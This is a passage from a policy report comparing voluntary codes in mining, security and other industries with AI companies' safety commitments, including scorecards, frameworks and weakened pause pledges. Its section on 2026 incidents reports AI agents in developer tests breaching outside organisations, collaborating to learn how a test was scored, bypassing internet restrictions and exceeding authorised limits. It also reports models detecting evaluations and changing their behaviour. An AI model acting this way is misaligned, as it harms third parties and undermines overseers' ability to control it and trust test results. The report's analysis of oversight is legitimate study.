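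The experiments measured opinions, not votes or legislation. In a real campaign, opponents would point out what a programme leaves out, and the effect on opinion might shrink or disappear. The issues were all environmental, so the results may not hold for police shootings near a mine or for AI.

### Pledges with and without checks

Malhotra and colleagues' results depend on how many companies join a programme, not on who checks them. Whether people react differently to a verified promise matters just as much for a code's credibility. If they don't, a company gets the same political benefit from an unchecked pledge as from one backed by an expensive audit.

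*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) offers some indirect evidence about AI pledges. People who trusted the government more were more likely to support both softer and stronger regulation of AI, while high trust in AI may reduce support for government intervention. The study found associations between attitudes and did not test how people react to a pledge. But if a safety pledge makes people trust AI more, it could weaken support for a law even if the company never keeps the pledge.

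A direct test would give randomly chosen groups different versions of the same news story about an AI company. One group would read only that the company had built a powerful model. The second would also read that it had signed a safety pledge, the third that an auditor chosen by the company was checking the pledge, and the fourth that someone else had assigned the auditor. All four would say how much they trusted the company and whether they wanted a law. If the second group trusted the company as much as the fourth, companies would gain no public trust by paying for checks. If the third and fourth groups gave the same answers, a company would have no reputational reason to let anyone else choose its auditor, although the Gujarat trial suggests that this choice affects whether the auditor's report is true.

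## Case histories: withdrawals, complaints and expulsions

In 2013, two of the best-known NGOs in the Voluntary Principles left because the initiative had not adopted stronger checks on companies. There is no public sign that it has ever expelled a company. Other codes have imposed sanctions more often, sometimes on governments, but several have also lost watchdog NGOs.

### Two NGOs leave the Voluntary Principles

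NGO members had been unhappy about the criteria for years. When the plenary opened membership to companies whose home governments had not joined, the NGOs issued a joint statement of "deep disappointment", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Security, human rights and business*. Freeman writes that the plenary was in crisis, even paralysis, over participation criteria from 2007 to 2009.

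By 2010 nine NGOs belonged to the Voluntary Principles. They had agreed to say that they "support the process and welcome the principles", which let them take part while continuing to criticise. In IHRB's *Have the Voluntary Principles Realised Their Full Potential?* (2010), a researcher who had represented Amnesty International in the drafting talks asked companies to report how training had changed behaviour, not just how many people had attended workshops.

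Members of the Voluntary Principles Initiative met in The Hague in March 2013 and talked mainly about outreach and implementation, according to *Participants in the Voluntary Principles Initiative Gather for 2013 Annual Plenary Meeting* (2013) by Foley Hoag, the law firm that then ran the secretariat. Oxfam America left the following month. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Oxfam leaves Voluntary Principles for Security and Human Rights multi-stakeholder initiative* quotes Oxfam's frustration at "the lack of meaningful progress in independent assurance" after more than ten years of discussion. Oxfam praised some companies for developing their own indicators, but thought independent assurance should be a condition of membership.

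Amnesty International (2013) told the secretariat on 29 May that it was leaving too. It had been concerned for some years that the initiative had no robust system for holding companies to account. Amnesty still supported the principles, which it had helped to write, and said it would use them to campaign for laws that require extractive companies to examine the human rights risks of their security arrangements.

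Both NGOs that left were in a better position to judge the code than most critics, since members receive each other's annual reports and attend the confidential meetings. They still didn't think it was credible without stronger checks, although Human Rights Watch had the same access and stayed. Neither departing NGO's statement accused a particular company of anything, so the departures are good evidence that membership proved little about a company, but weak evidence that members behaved badly.

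Two years later, the plenary began requiring the presentations that members now give each other. The timing suggests that the departures put some pressure on the remaining members, but the rules still don't include the kind of outside check Oxfam wanted.

The departures also changed the mix of NGOs. IHRB's *Moving Beyond Voluntarism* (2022) observes that some of those now taking part, such as International Alert and Search for Common Ground, are more committed to working with companies on the ground to build peace. That work may do a lot of good, but if the NGOs that care most about outside checks leave first, those that remain will press less hard for them. New members may partly offset this. The Voluntary Principles Initiative made seven more NGOs full members in 2025–26, including a Mozambican human rights group, and local groups are more likely than international ones to hear what happens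 near a mine.

### No recorded expulsions

Members have had a formal dispute procedure since 2007. FIDH describes an earlier edition of the rules under which members could also declare a participant inactive for failing to submit an adequate annual report. No public document appears to name a company that was expelled or declared inactive.

The Voluntary Principles Initiative's *VPI Activities Report 2023/24* (2024) announces a record number of admissions at one plenary, including those of Alcoa, Fortescue and Pan American Silver as full members. The report for 2025–26 lists OMV and Aris Mining as new Engaged members. Neither report mentions a removal, a resignation or a compliance review.

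Companies do leave, however. Freeman counted 32 corporate members in 2020, and IHRB counted 28 in June 2022, including five still Engaged. If both counts use the same definition, at least four companies left in about two years. The public cannot tell whether they lost interest, merged or resigned to avoid an investigation.

A record without expulsions doesn't show whether a code has excellent members and a firm board or much worse members and a lenient one. For example, if a code has had 30 members for 20 years, each member has a 0.1% chance of committing a serious breach in any year, and the board expels half of those that do, then the chance of an expulsion is 0.05% per member-year. The chance of no expulsions over the 600 member-years is 0.9995⁶⁰⁰, or about 74%. If serious breaches were ten times as common but the board expelled only one offender in 20, the chance of no expulsions would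 be the same.

If serious breaches occurred at the higher rate and the board expelled half the offenders, the chance of no expulsions would be only about 5%. The lack of recorded expulsions therefore suggests that, if serious breaches are fairly common, the initiative does not expel many of the companies responsible. This inference assumes that expulsions become public, but the Voluntary Principles Initiative keeps its compliance reviews confidential.

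### What field studies found

For EarthRights International's *Assessing and Improving the Voluntary Principles on Security & Human Rights*, researchers surveyed communities in Nigeria and interviewed people from companies, NGOs and the government to find out what was happening near company sites. They concluded that the code appeared to be "largely a failure" there. Residents reported continuing friction, and security forces were still committing grave abuses in connection with oil and other extractive operations, including those of member companies such as Chevron and Shell.

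EarthRights attributes much of this to how companies carried out the code. They had adopted policies, trained staff and reported on the policies' spread through the corporation, but had paid little attention to daily dealings between their staff, the security forces and residents. The principles recommend regular consultation with local communities, but people in several oil-producing communities said that nobody consulted them about security and that they felt too intimidated to take part. This gap between policy and practice closely fits the definition of decoupling.

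The initiative's structure made these failures harder to correct. Communities could not see its confidential proceedings or raise a grievance against a member. EarthRights thought the internal procedures for dealing with non-compliance, which were then new, were cumbersome and untested.

EarthRights chose Nigeria because it is a hard test, arguing that if the principles could work in the Niger Delta, they could work almost anywhere. Failure there is therefore weaker evidence about easier places. EarthRights itself thought Colombia compared favourably, partly because the American and Colombian governments took an active part. Of its two main historical examples, the military assault on Ogoni communities in the mid-1990s came before the code existed, and the destruction of the community of Odioma in 2005 came about four years after the code's launch. EarthRights is also not a neutral observer,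 since it has represented Nigerians in lawsuits against Chevron and Shell.

Freeman reads the history more favourably. He describes only one recent fatal incident involving a member company, in July 2012, when police in Cajamarca, Peru, killed three people protesting against a planned gold mine. He treats the claim that the code has saved many lives as a "rebuttable presumption", to be accepted until disproved. That is generous to the code, because the documents most likely to disprove the claim are confidential.

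A case history can show that a board used a rule, or that nobody consulted a village about security, but neither account can establish what would have happened without the code. The abuses in Nigeria might have been worse, or the larger companies might have trained their guards just as well for fear of lawsuits.

Even a fall in reported harm is hard to interpret. IHRB points out that incidents may decline because rebels and the government have begun peace talks. Complaints may decline because residents have stopped trusting the complaints procedure. If reports of sexual violence by guards fall, the guards may be behaving better, or women may be staying at home to avoid them.

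#### Working groups in member countries

Messner, Blyth and Wäfler (2020), in *From Commitment to Impact*, studied the local groups in which companies, officials and NGOs try to carry out the principles. Between April 2018 and March 2019, their team reviewed documents, conducted interviews and focus groups, and attended some of the local groups' meetings. Several groups had achieved concrete results. In Ghana, the mining company Newmont helped arrange army training that became compulsory for units sent to mine sites. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, a group that formed after reports of abuses in a mining area drafted model agreements for companies to use with government forces.

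The Indonesian group collapsed. Local NGOs did not consider it neutral or credible, and leaks of confidential information to the media caused discord with the companies and the government. Stricter secrecy would have done little to reassure NGOs that already doubted the group's neutrality, though supporters of the Voluntary Principles' secrecy could cite the leaks as evidence that participants need confidentiality to speak frankly.

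Most of the successes Messner and colleagues describe are meetings, courses and agreements. These could reduce violence, but the study does not measure whether they did. The study was also not fully independent. The British government, a member of the initiative, paid for the research, and Messner and Blyth worked for the Fund for Peace, an NGO member.

Vandome and Vines (2021), in *Mozambique and the Voluntary Principles on Security and Human Rights*, supported the Mozambican government's plan to join the Voluntary Principles Initiative but warned that membership alone would not significantly improve human rights. They considered a free press and open civic space vital for checking whether anyone followed the principles. Mozambique became an Engaged member in May 2024. In December 2025, its government was still promising to develop the national action plan that the initiative requires of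 Engaged governments. The initiative may be holding Mozambique to its conditions, or governments may be able to remain Engaged for years without meeting them.

### Governments that left EITI

EITI has publicly removed and suspended governments. In 2010 its Board dropped Equatorial Guinea, which had not completed Validation in time. Azerbaijan's case was more embarrassing because it had been the first country to meet EITI's requirements in full. The Board downgraded it in 2015 over restrictions on civil society groups. In March 2017 the Board suspended Azerbaijan because the government had not done enough to lift the restrictions, and Azerbaijan withdrew within days.

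The United States stopped implementing EITI in November 2017, a few months before its first Validation was due to start, so it was not assessed. American officials said that EITI's requirements did not fit US law.

These exits show that a voluntary code has limited power, since a government can leave if it dislikes its assessment or expects to. But EITI had already announced what it found wrong in Azerbaijan, so lenders and journalists could draw conclusions from the government's departure. When a company leaves the Voluntary Principles, outsiders usually don't have that kind of information about it.

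The exits can also mislead researchers. A study that compares only current EITI members with other countries will leave out some of EITI's worst failures, or even count them as non-members, making EITI look more effective than it was. Researchers can avoid this by following every country that ever joined.

### Watchdogs that left other codes

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, left GNI in October 2013, after Edward Snowden disclosed the extent of US surveillance. It objected that the US government had prevented GNI's companies from sharing crucial information about surveillance with the other members. A better assessor would not have solved this problem, because the companies could not legally show an assessor that information either. New York University's Center for Business and Human Rights left in 2016, mainly because it thought GNI's method of assessing companies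 was too weak.

Under the Kimberley Process, which began in 2003, governments certify that shipments of rough diamonds have not financed rebel movements. It is not fully a multi-stakeholder code, because only governments can vote, while industry and NGOs take part as observers. In 2004 it imposed its most serious sanction, removing the Republic of the Congo because the country could not explain where the diamonds it exported came from. It readmitted the country three years later.

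In 2010 IHRB attributed the relative fame of the Kimberley Process and EITI partly to their clear aims. But the Kimberley Process's clear definition of a conflict diamond left out abuses by governments, so a shipment could comply even if it came from a place where soldiers had shot miners. Zimbabwean soldiers killed many miners in the Marange diamond fields in 2008, but the Kimberley Process allowed exports from Marange in 2011. Global Witness, an NGO that had helped to create the scheme, left that December.

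Earthsight's *NGOs urge ‘immediate’ reform at ethical wood label to fight global deforestation* (2021) reports that Greenpeace, an early advocate of the Forest Stewardship Council, had left the council over its flaws. Other groups demanded immediate reforms in an open letter, accusing the council of failing to protect forests and indigenous people.

The Forest Stewardship Council and GNI both used outside assessors when these groups left, so the independent assurance that Oxfam asked for might not have kept every NGO in the Voluntary Principles. An outside check also has to cover the conduct the NGO cares about, and the assessor has to be able to see that conduct.

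### Removal for missing a report

Some codes expel members routinely. The UN Global Compact's *Delisted Participants* lists 16,111 removals of companies, associations and other bodies, usually for missing a report. The Compact expelled one American business association, for example, at least two years after it joined, for "failure to communicate progress".

These removals show that a voluntary code can openly expel many members without collapsing. The Voluntary Principles are much smaller, and losing one large oil company would reduce their funding and influence. Still, the fear that any public sanction would destroy a code looks exaggerated.

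Companies may also drop out when a code's requirements increase. By 2013 about 700 security companies had signed the private security code, which involved little more than endorsing a text. When ICoCA opened that September, with fees, reporting and the prospect of an outside audit, 135 companies joined as founding members. This is what one would expect if many signatories wanted to be listed without taking on these obligations, but some may have closed, merged or waited to see how the association developed. The fall in numbers also does not show how any company's guards behaved. ICoCA's status labels are not enough to judge that either, and outsiders would need to know what happened to complaints against individual companies.

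### MSI Integrity's review of forty codes

*Not Fit-for-Purpose* found that few codes publish the outcomes of complaints. Over a decade of research, MSI Integrity interviewed hundreds of people, analysed more than 1,500 pages of procedures, and observed codes' meetings. It did not examine all 40 codes on every point. Its review of monitoring procedures, for example, compared the ten oldest with the ten newest.

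| What MSI Integrity looked for | What it found |
|---|---|
| People from affected populations on the main governing body | 13% of codes that disclose its composition |
| Monitoring reports published online | Half of the codes reviewed that monitor compliance |
| A list of suspended or expelled members | 11 of 18 codes with the power to discipline members |
| A grievance mechanism of the code's own | 27 codes |
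| Specific outcomes of complaints published | 7 of those 27 |
| Total number of complaints published | 4 |
| Formal help for people who complain | 6 |
| Harmed people consulted on the remedy | 3 codes require it |

Most of the codes did not require unannounced audits or spot checks. None of the 20 codes in the monitoring review had rules covering the full range of problems people face when they report abuse, such as reprisals or an interpreter who works for the company. MSI Integrity also found that disputed allegations could cause long delays, and that in the worst cases members withdrew instead of fixing the problem.

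These counts are useful because anyone with the documents can check them. They measure how often codes lacked a procedure or withheld information, but not how members behaved, since a code with poor paperwork might still have honest members.

MSI Integrity goes further and concludes that the "grand experiment has failed". Its reasons include continuing serious abuses in industries and companies that the codes cover, but the codes may still have prevented other abuses. It also argues that the codes have produced little evidence of success after nearly 30 years. This is a fair complaint against organisations that advertise their benefits, but it shows only that success is unproven. MSI Integrity has a stronger case when it argues that governments should not automatically accept membership as evidence that a company has done enough to prevent abuse.

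The report also concedes that codes can be "important and necessary venues for learning, dialogue, and trust-building", and that this sometimes leads to better outcomes for the people affected. It argues that codes can achieve results when companies are committed to change, but can do little when that goodwill breaks down. This fits the learning theory for willing companies and the free-riding theory for unwilling ones. It also means a code's enforcement rules matter most for the members least likely to volunteer information.

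### Freeman's reply

Freeman called the verdict premature in a reply on the blog of the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic, where MSI Integrity's research had begun. He described the experiment as bold "but not quite so grand", because its founders expected codes only to provide a starting point for holding companies to account. They wanted laws to complement the codes wherever governments would pass them.

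He limited his defence to four codes that he had helped to found or govern: the Voluntary Principles, EITI, GNI and the Fair Labor Association, which covers clothing and farm supply chains. This gives him detailed knowledge and an obvious stake. He nevertheless named a serious flaw in each:

- The Fair Labor Association had no trade unions on its board.
- The Voluntary Principles had inadequate external transparency and accountability.
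- Governments periodically harassed anti-corruption activists who worked in or alongside EITI's national groups.
- People thought GNI protected free expression and privacy online in general, when it covered only companies' responses to government demands.

Freeman also wrote that all four codes have "highly developed accountability mechanisms" that compel companies to demonstrate their efforts to the other members. For the Voluntary Principles, this is hard to reconcile with the flaw he admits, unless accountability to fellow members is distinct from accountability to the public. In that case, a company might answer an NGO's difficult questions in a closed meeting, and the code might do some good, but outsiders would still have no reason to trust one member more than another.

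Much of the disagreement arises because Freeman judges the codes by what their founders set out to do, while MSI Integrity judges them by what governments, consumers and companies came to rely on them for. Someone who lives beside a mine has more reason to care about the second standard, because the founders' modest intentions are no help if officials have treated the mining company's membership as a reason not to regulate it.

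The two sides agree on more than the titles of their articles suggest. Both want stronger laws, and both think the codes should give more weight to people in the countries where companies operate. In his essay on the twentieth anniversary of the Voluntary Principles, Freeman, the code's founder, also called for a comprehensive, independent study of its impact.

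## How far AI companies have kept their commitments

The AI commitments date only from 2023, and researchers have no good comparison group of non-signatories because most leading Western developers signed at least one. Researchers also lack a public record of dangerous model behaviour comparable to the register of emissions from American plants. The evidence comes mainly from scorecards, in which outsiders compare what companies promised with what they published, and from a few incidents in 2026.

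### Scoring the White House promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies that had accepted the 2023 White House commitments. It divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the original wording, and looked for evidence that each company met them. The evidence had to come from the company itself and be public by 31 December 2024, so leaks, journalism and outside tests did not count.

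Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations and agreed on 363 (about 76%). The whole team settled the rest by discussion. Two people guessing would agree about half the time, so the wording left a lot to judgment.

One indicator concerns access to a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The companies promised to limit access to "those whose job function requires it". Wang and colleagues gave a point if a company publicly described such limits for the weights specifically, not just for its code or data. Amazon got a zero on this indicator because the researchers found no statement that only the staff who need the weights can reach them. They also found nothing about a programme to detect insider threats to its model. Amazon did earn a point for describing how it secures weights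 on its cloud service, so it scored one out of three for weight security.

Amazon probably does not let every employee download the weights. The zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence of such a restriction.

Across all the indicators, the average score was 52%. OpenAI had the highest score, 83%, and Apple the lowest, 13%. Weight security had the worst results, with an average of 17% and zeros for 11 of the 16 companies. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9%. The difference comes from Palantir, which a detailed grid credits with all three points but the text lists among the zeros.)

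Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, but Wang and colleagues give several reasons for counting a lack of published evidence as a failure. The companies made their promises in public, partly to earn public trust. Each company can also raise its own score by publishing evidence. Some secrecy about security is justified, but at least one company met each of the indicators for model-weight security, which suggests that others could disclose more without helping anyone steal the weights.

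Scoring companies on what they disclose is a reasonable way to measure credibility, because outsiders learn little from a promise they can't check. But it measures security poorly, since a company with excellent protection that says nothing about it gets the same zero as a company with no protection.

The scoring also gave some companies too much credit. Companies that make no images or audio got all four points for watermarking them, which added 13 percentage points to their scores. Yes-or-no scoring also gives a weak programme the same point as a strong one. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first companies signed, reported that Google, Microsoft and Meta rewarded outsiders for finding flaws but excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. All three got the point for including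 AI systems in such a programme.

OpenAI received full marks for red-teaming. Yet Transformer cites an OpenAI whistleblower who told the Washington Post that the company rushed its GPT-4o tests into one week and planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to launch. The scoring rules exclude this kind of evidence.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. This doesn't show that the Forum improves its members' conduct, because membership could earn a company two of the 30 points, for sharing information. The Forum also admits only frontier developers, whereas some of the other signatories mostly don't develop models and had few model weights to guard. Companies might have done much of what earned them points without the commitments. For example, all 16 reported what their models can do, which they had to do to sell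 them. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report on each commitment after six months, partly to show what they changed because of it.

### Who published a safety framework

The Seoul promise is easier to check, because a company has either published a frontier AI safety framework or it hasn't. Twenty companies eventually made the promise, and the original sixteen had until February 2025 to keep it. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* tracks the results:

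- Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI published frameworks.
- IBM summarised its existing practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.
- 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu published nothing.

A few companies were late. xAI had only a draft in March 2025. An earlier copy of METR's tracker listed Nvidia among the companies that had not published, so it was apparently late too.

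The Seoul commitment probably got companies to publish their policies. METR's August 2024 analysis covered policies from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and METR (2025) added nine more the following March. Some of those nine companies may have been preparing for the EU's AI Act anyway, but the timing fits the Seoul deadline well. The commitment set a fixed date and called for a public document, which made it easy to embarrass a company that did nothing.

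That pressure seems to have stopped working after the deadline. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* still counted twelve published policies in December 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), using evidence up to 3 June 2026, found that Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) still had no published framework more than a year after the deadline. Mistral has signed the EU Code of Practice, so it might have given the AI Office an unpublished framework.

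The sixteen original signatories promised to do more than publish a framework. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that most of them had not fully kept their promise. Its examples include Meta, which had published a framework, as well as Mistral and xAI.

### What the frameworks commit companies to

Publishing a framework doesn't show that the framework is good. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed all twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

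Those industries have had decades to develop their methods, so the researchers acknowledge that a low score for an AI company may be natural. They therefore also calculated what a company would score if it matched the best of the twelve on every criterion. It would score 51%, almost three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, where the same calculation gave 75% and the median was 20%. A company can appoint an internal auditor even if it doesn't know how to measure the risk that it will lose control of a model, but seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audit.

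Many frameworks also use phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions, including whether to pause development. A company that says it "may consider" a pause when a model crosses a danger threshold could release that model the next day without breaking its promise. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks may be more useful to the companies than to outsiders who want to hold them to account. They caution that they assessed documents, and that the companies' practice may be better or worse.

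### The 2026 safety index

The Future of Life Institute campaigns against extreme risks from AI. For its index, it collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. It used public documents, news reports, test results and a survey, which five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew, and the institute averaged the grades.

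The table compares the overall grades with the institute's findings on three voluntary commitments. The OECD column shows who answered the questionnaire on the G7 code.

| Company | Seoul framework | OECD questionnaire | EU Code of Practice | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Published | Answered | Signed | C+ |
| OpenAI | Published | Answered | Signed | C |
| Google DeepMind | Published | Answered | Signed | C |
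| Meta | Published | No answer | Refused | D+ |
| Z.ai | Promised but not published | No answer; based outside the G7 | No public position | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | Did not sign | No answer; based outside the G7 | No public position | D− |
| xAI | Published | No answer | Signed the safety chapter | F |
| DeepSeek | Did not sign | No answer; based outside the G7 | No public position | F |
| Mistral | Promised but not published | No answer | Signed | F |

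The three companies that took part in everything have the best grades, partly because of the grading method. The index's indicators include all three commitments and answering the institute's own survey. Another indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, which measures agreement with a policy rather than whether the company keeps its promises.

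xAI and Mistral show how little a signature can prove. Both accepted the Seoul commitments and at least part of the EU Code, and both failed. Alibaba Cloud had signed neither and did slightly better.

The Future of Life Institute judged that the three leading companies in the table gave substantive answers to the OECD questionnaire. Meta, xAI and Mistral, all based in G7 countries, did not answer it. Because the process is voluntary, the companies that outsiders most need information about can skip it.

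The institute's grades are limited evidence of companies' conduct. The institute can't verify most of the companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that several panel members share the institute's concerns about advanced AI. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies that release their models' weights and let customers add their own controls. That might explain a low mark for some safeguards, but not why Mistral hasn't published the framework it promised.

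The index also isn't fully independent support for Stelling and colleagues' ranking. Both put Anthropic first, but they draw on much of the same material. The index's section on frameworks uses indicators and evidence from SaferAI, the non-profit where Stelling and colleagues did their work, although the institute's panel chose the grades.

Four companies' overall grades fell from the previous edition, in winter 2025, and only Meta's rose. The institute had added one panel member and two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, so some of the decline could come from these changes.

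### Rewriting the promise to pause

A company can avoid breaking a promise by changing it first. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

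The case for this condition is that a pause by one company may achieve little if the others carry on. Suppose three companies are within a month of each other in development, and one stops for six months to improve its safeguards. A rival releases an equally dangerous model a month later, perhaps with weaker safeguards, and the company that stopped loses customers and influence. Outsiders also had reason to doubt that any company would keep a promise that could harm it so much.

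The condition could, however, excuse nearly every company from pausing. If three companies are within a month of each other, none has a significant lead, so none has to pause, however dangerous its model is. Each can continue because the others do, while still following its own policy. Stelling and colleagues warned that frameworks that measure risk relative to competitors could lead companies to collectively weaken their standards. The company also judges for itself how large its lead is.

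The new policy is weaker in some respects, but parts of it are easier to verify. Anthropic now relies more on published safety roadmaps and risk reports, and the Future of Life Institute credits it with committing to third-party audits. Outsiders can check whether a report appeared and whether an auditor reviewed it, but they could not check a promise to stop until the dangerous situation had arisen.

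The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally, and its reviewers complained of "moving goalposts". Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. But they want well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time under terms that everyone can verify. The proposals don't define what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

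Companies can have good reasons to change their frameworks, since they wrote the early ones before they knew much about the risks. But Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had become weaker without a clear justification. If a company doesn't list and explain its changes, outsiders can't easily tell whether it has learned something or only wants fewer obligations.

Laws that enforce these promises may also encourage companies to promise less. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company with a vague framework is less likely to be fined than one with a precise framework. A legal minimum for the contents of frameworks would reduce this problem.

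### The breaches of 2026

In mid-2026, several AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into outside organisations' systems during tests run by the agents' developers. These incidents showed more about the companies' conduct than a scorecard could, because they affected people outside the companies.

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, disclosed on 16 July that someone had attacked its systems a few days earlier. On 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The agents had been in a test of their hacking abilities and were supposed to be isolated from each other.

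On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three organisations during tests it had set up incorrectly. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the tests dated back to April. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. Later that month, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites over the summer, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026).

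On 26 August, METR, Redwood Research and OpenAI each published a report on the Hugging Face attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that the attack's main aim was to learn how the test was scored rather than to steal the answers.

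METR could hardly have reached these findings without OpenAI's records of what the agents did and wrote. But METR and Redwood investigated one known incident after it had ended, so their reports can't show how many similar incidents went unnoticed. That is a question for evaluators with continuing access to a company's systems.

Several pauses followed:

- OpenAI stopped one kind of reinforcement learning, aimed at preparing its latest models for release, for two weeks in August. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).
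- Anthropic halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it announced on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).
- OpenAI announced a broader pause in late September, after an agent bypassed internet restrictions during training. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that it covered other training, testing and tool use by the company's most capable models.
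- OpenAI also shelved a model that it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

### Why the companies disclosed the breaches

The commitments don't seem to be the main reason the public learned about the Hugging Face attack. Hugging Face announced the attack four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. Once Hugging Face was investigating, OpenAI could not count on keeping its role secret.

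OpenAI had also made no clear promise. Before the attack, it told the Future of Life Institute in a survey that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of a serious incident. Anthropic had a written procedure, but designed it to meet California law and the EU's AI Act.

Even those laws may not have required the companies to tell the public. California's law covers four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the fourth involves a model that deceives its developer's controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent that breaks into another company's server without hurting anyone might fit none of them. Incident reports under the EU Code go to the authorities, not to the public.

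Anthropic's disclosure is harder to explain. It came two weeks after Hugging Face's, when any company that had run similar tests had good reason to search its own records and disclose what it found before another victim did. Anthropic may also have disclosed the breaches because it thought it should. Both explanations could be true, and the timing fits either. Official investigations can explain less of the early disclosures, since a Senate inquiry into OpenAI began only in September, but they may have made it riskier to hide anything afterwards.

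The frameworks more clearly influenced what the companies did with their models. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the "critical" level for hacking in its framework. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). Frameworks are supposed to prompt this kind of pause, although publicity about the Hugging Face attack must have made the decision easier.

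The other pauses show that a company may stop some work even after weakening its pledge to do so, but they don't show that the old pledges were unnecessary. Most of the pauses were partial, the August ones lasted only weeks, and each company chose what to stop. OpenAI said in September that it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, but it gave outsiders no test for whether that confidence was justified.

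## Which findings carry over to frontier AI companies

Most of the evidence on codes comes from mines, chemical plants and supplier factories, and AI developers differ from all of these. No published study appears to compare AI safety commitments with the codes for mining or private security. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) instead reviews proposals that borrow from nuclear safety, aviation, pharmaceuticals and finance, and Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, draw lessons from food testing, consumer products and aviation. Any conclusion about how the findings on mining and security codes apply to AI is therefore an inference from what researchers know about each industry, and nobody has tested it directly.

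### Whether outsiders can see a breach

Outsiders can detect abuses at a mine more easily than broken safety commitments at an AI company. When police shoot two people outside a mine, the company does not control the bodies, relatives or witnesses, so someone outside it knows there are grounds for a complaint, though the code may handle it badly. If an AI developer promises four weeks of safety tests and stops after one, outsiders cannot see that it stopped early. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) points out that even directors, senior managers and employees on other projects may not know whether a company is following its own framework.

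AI companies are therefore probably less likely to be exposed than mining companies, which makes it easier for them to pretend to comply. Peer review should also be weaker in AI. Members of the Voluntary Principles can at least compare a company's presentation with press reports from the area around its mine. ICoCA's network of local groups has no obvious equivalent in AI either, because no local community would notice that a company had skipped a test.

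Employees are the most likely witnesses to a breach. According to Homewood and colleagues, employees may keep quiet because they fear retaliation, doubt that speaking up will change anything, or worry about breaking a confidentiality agreement. They may also stand to gain if the company releases the model or its share price rises. Legal protection for whistleblowers matters more in AI because few other people could report a breach.

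Records partly make up for the lack of witnesses, because a developer can log every test and an outsider can rerun it on the same model. The repeat measurements that helped keep auditors honest in Gujarat should therefore be easier to arrange in AI than in mining, though they would still depend on the company to keep complete logs and the right version of the model. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) notes that recent models also detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour. A repeat test can confirm that the first tester reported the result accurately, but the model may behave differently in ordinary use.

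### Whether the people harmed can complain

Some victims of AI are as easy to identify as the victims of a careless guard. Hugging Face, for example, knew that someone had attacked it and had the technical staff to investigate. But safety frameworks mostly concern catastrophes that have not happened. If poor security at a developer adds a one-in-a-thousand chance that terrorists will steal a model and use it to make a weapon, millions of people are slightly less safe, but none has an injury to report.

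The older codes' lessons about grievance mechanisms therefore apply mainly to the more ordinary harms of AI, such as fraud or damage to another company's systems. For the gravest risks, the people enforcing a code can't wait for complaints before deciding what to investigate. It is also harder to decide who should represent the people affected. A mining code can give a seat to a group from the district around a mine, whereas an engineered pandemic could affect everyone.

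### Buyers and chip suppliers

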